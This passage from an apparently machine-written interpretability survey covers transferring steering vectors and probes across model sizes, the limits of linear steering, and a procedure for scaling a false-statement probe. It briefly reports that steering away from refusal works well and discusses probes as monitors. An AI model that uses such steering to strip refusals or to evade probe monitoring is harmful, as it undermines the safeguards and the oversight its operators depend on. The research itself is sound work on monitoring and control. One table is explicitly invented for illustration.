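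These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Some questions favour one answer regardless of steering, which alone would make the two sets of preferences similar. If neither vector had any effect, the preferences would correlate perfectly. A better measure would compare how much each vector changed the preferences.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between two models without running any text. Models in a family share a vocabulary, so Lee and colleagues took the vectors each model uses to score 100,000 possible next tokens and chose the map that best turned one model's vectors into the other's. They then applied the map to steering vectors from middle layers.

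Researchers translated steering vectors from Llama-3 1B and 3B to the 8B model for seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals), hallucination, myopia, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each test question had two answers, and they plotted how the probability of the target answer changed with steering strength. In most cases, the translated vector had a similar effect to the 8B model's own. Vectors for toxicity also worked across four sizes of GPT-2, on 1,199 prompts.

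The method probably works because adding a token's scoring vector to the residual stream makes that token more likely, even several layers before the end. When Lee and colleagues translated the myopia vector from 8B to 3B, the tokens closest to it included "simpler" and "immediate". The method should therefore suit behaviours that favour particular words. It may not suit every model family, because the token vectors of the Gemma 2 models line up poorly across sizes. Bello and colleagues' method, which matches activations instead, worked on Gemma 2.

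The largest jump so far is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026). Reasoning models often recheck their work when they don't need to, so Vitenko looked for a direction that makes them carry on instead. Vitenko took 35 places in one Qwen3-1.7B solution where the model was about to express doubt. An auxiliary network described the activation at each place in words, Vitenko changed the predicted doubt to a continuation, and a second network turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The steering vector is the average difference between the two resulting activations.

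Affine maps transferred this vector to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters. The vector shortened solutions to 400 maths questions by 30% to 35% at all four sizes tested. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

Vitenko had to retune the steering strength for each model. Other teams will probably need to do the same, since Ali and colleagues found that steering had less effect in larger Llama-2 models. They also found that steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it at all three sizes, perhaps because chat training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. Testing a vector in only one direction could therefore understate or overstate how well it works.

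### Translating a probe

A probe needs the reverse map. If *R* predicts the small model's activation from the large one's, the small model's probe **w** gives the large model's activation the score

**w**ᵀ(*R***h**_large) = (*R*ᵀ**w**)ᵀ**h**_large,

apart from a constant that only moves the threshold. The translated probe is therefore *R*ᵀ**w**, not *M***w**.

Sadeghi and Becker translated both probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, so if a model's own probe scores 0.90, a translated one would score between 0.82 and 0.86. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models are too close in size to show how well translation works between 1B and 70B models, but the result suggests testing probes and steering vectors separately.

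### What translation cannot add

A map can only translate what the small model already represents. If two classes have the same average activation in the small model, the difference between those averages is zero apart from noise, and so is its translation. The outputs of the map from Gemma-2-2B also span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions. If the larger model represents a new concept in the remaining 1,280, no vector from the smaller model will translate to it.

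It is worse if the small model has a narrower concept that looks like the right one. Suppose its "truth" vector, computed from statements without negation, tracks only how closely a city is associated with a country. An accurate map would carry it to the large model's association direction. Steering would seem to work on "Paris is in France" but push the wrong way on "Paris is not in France". The large model might also have a good truth direction, but the translated vector would not steer along it.

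The studies by Bello, Lee, Vitenko and their colleagues all use behaviours that the source model already shows. Their success is evidence that models of different sizes share many directions, but it is not evidence either way about concepts that only the larger model has.

### A failure that steering did not fix

Even if a probe works on the large model, a team may be unable to steer with it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten were right. The model could evidently answer these questions, so pushing its activations towards those of correct answers might have helped.

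A linear probe applied at the end of the answer distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing the more common class would give 66.7%, so the signal is weak. The abstract lists 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the balanced accuracy is 62.3% in the results section. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy.

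Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions. They varied the direction, the strength, the number of layers and whether the vector came from the end of the prompt or the end of the answer. None reliably improved accuracy. These are some of the results, alongside other interventions:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction for each kind of failure | −0.2 |
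| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Adding the direction shared by all failures | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erasing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| A learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |
| Taking the majority of ten answers | +7.4 |

The steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers when Liu examined the full replies, and the same code successfully steered refusal, so the method was not simply too weak or broken. Nine versions on Qwen2.5-7B did not help either.

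Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the overthinking direction and the computation needed to answer correctly. By Liu's measure, 88% of the overthinking direction is shared with a general direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Timing may also matter, because a probe at the end of the prompt was right only 54.4% of the time. Most of the readable signal therefore appears while the model is answering, when correction may come too late.

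Liu suggests measuring this overlap before trying to steer, because the refusal direction has almost none. But nearly any unrelated direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would also have almost none, so the comparison does not show that low overlap predicts successful steering.

The 95% interval for the first row of the table runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The learned nonlinear edit did help slightly, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. The study's results cover only fixed linear steering on two models, with 7B and 8B parameters.

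The activations were still useful for monitoring. Accuracy on the 60% of questions selected by a correctness probe was 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Vitenko found a similar gap between reading and steering. A probe could predict whether the next check would turn a wrong answer into a right one, with an AUROC of 0.84, but two attempts to preserve the useful checks did not improve the balance between accuracy and length.

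Researchers disagree about whether activations can be used to predict which behaviours will respond to steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the activations of the two classes lie further apart. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that such measures are poor predictors. Adding examples improved its steering vectors even as the raw difference between the classes shrank. Until this is settled, a team has to test steering directly on each behaviour.

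### Moving a probe from 1B to 70B

Suppose a team has a probe for false statements on a 1B chat model and wants one on the 70B chat model from the same family, which also comes in 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B. The evidence above suggests this procedure:

1. Write down the score the 70B probe must reach and the result that would stop the move. Build pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide the label, include negations in the training data, and keep whole topics aside for testing.
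2. Train probes on the 1B, 3B, 7B and 14B chat models with 32, 100, 316, 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000 labels, using three random samples each time. Four sizes spanning a factor of about ten are roughly what Wu and Wei needed for a stable slope. Search for the best layer again on every model, and try both a last-token probe and an all-layer probe.
3. Forecast the score at 32B, then measure it. An error of more than 0.05 would be unusual by Wu and Wei's results and means that the team should not rely on its forecast for 70B.
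4. At all five sizes, test the probes on other kinds of opposites (such as "larger than" and "smaller than"), new topics, statements inside a conversation, and long inputs. Run a classifier that sees only the words on the same data. Check too that the model itself can judge the statements, so that ignorance doesn't pass for a missing concept.
5. If the team also wants to steer, compute a difference-in-means direction at 14B and 32B. Add and subtract it at several strengths, compare it with random directions of the same length, and read full replies as well as multiple-choice answers. Measure the effect on unrelated text, and after erasing the direction, train another probe to see what is left.
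6. Train the final probe on the 70B model, repeat the transfer tests, and repeat the steering tests if they apply. Set a new threshold using data like the traffic the probe will monitor.

The fourth step matters most for deciding whether to go on. Here are invented AUROCs for two probes that do equally well on ordinary test examples:

| Model | Ordinary test, both probes | New opposites, probe A | New opposites, probe B |
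|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 3B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 7B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 32B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

A scaling law fitted to the first four rows of the ordinary test predicts scores of 0.93 at 32B and 0.94 at 70B, so by that measure both probes are ready for use on larger models. Probe A's transfer also improves with model size, so its poor score at 1B is no reason to reject it. Probe B improves only on the kind of statement it was trained on, which suggests that a narrower feature is becoming easier to decode in the larger models.

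Probe B's result should stop the move, provided the models can judge the new statements when asked. A missed forecast should not stop it, because the team can measure the 70B model directly. Failed steering rules out using the direction for control, but the probe may still work as a monitor. Truth might become readable on the new opposites somewhere between 32B and 70B, but the team would have to show that on the 70B model.
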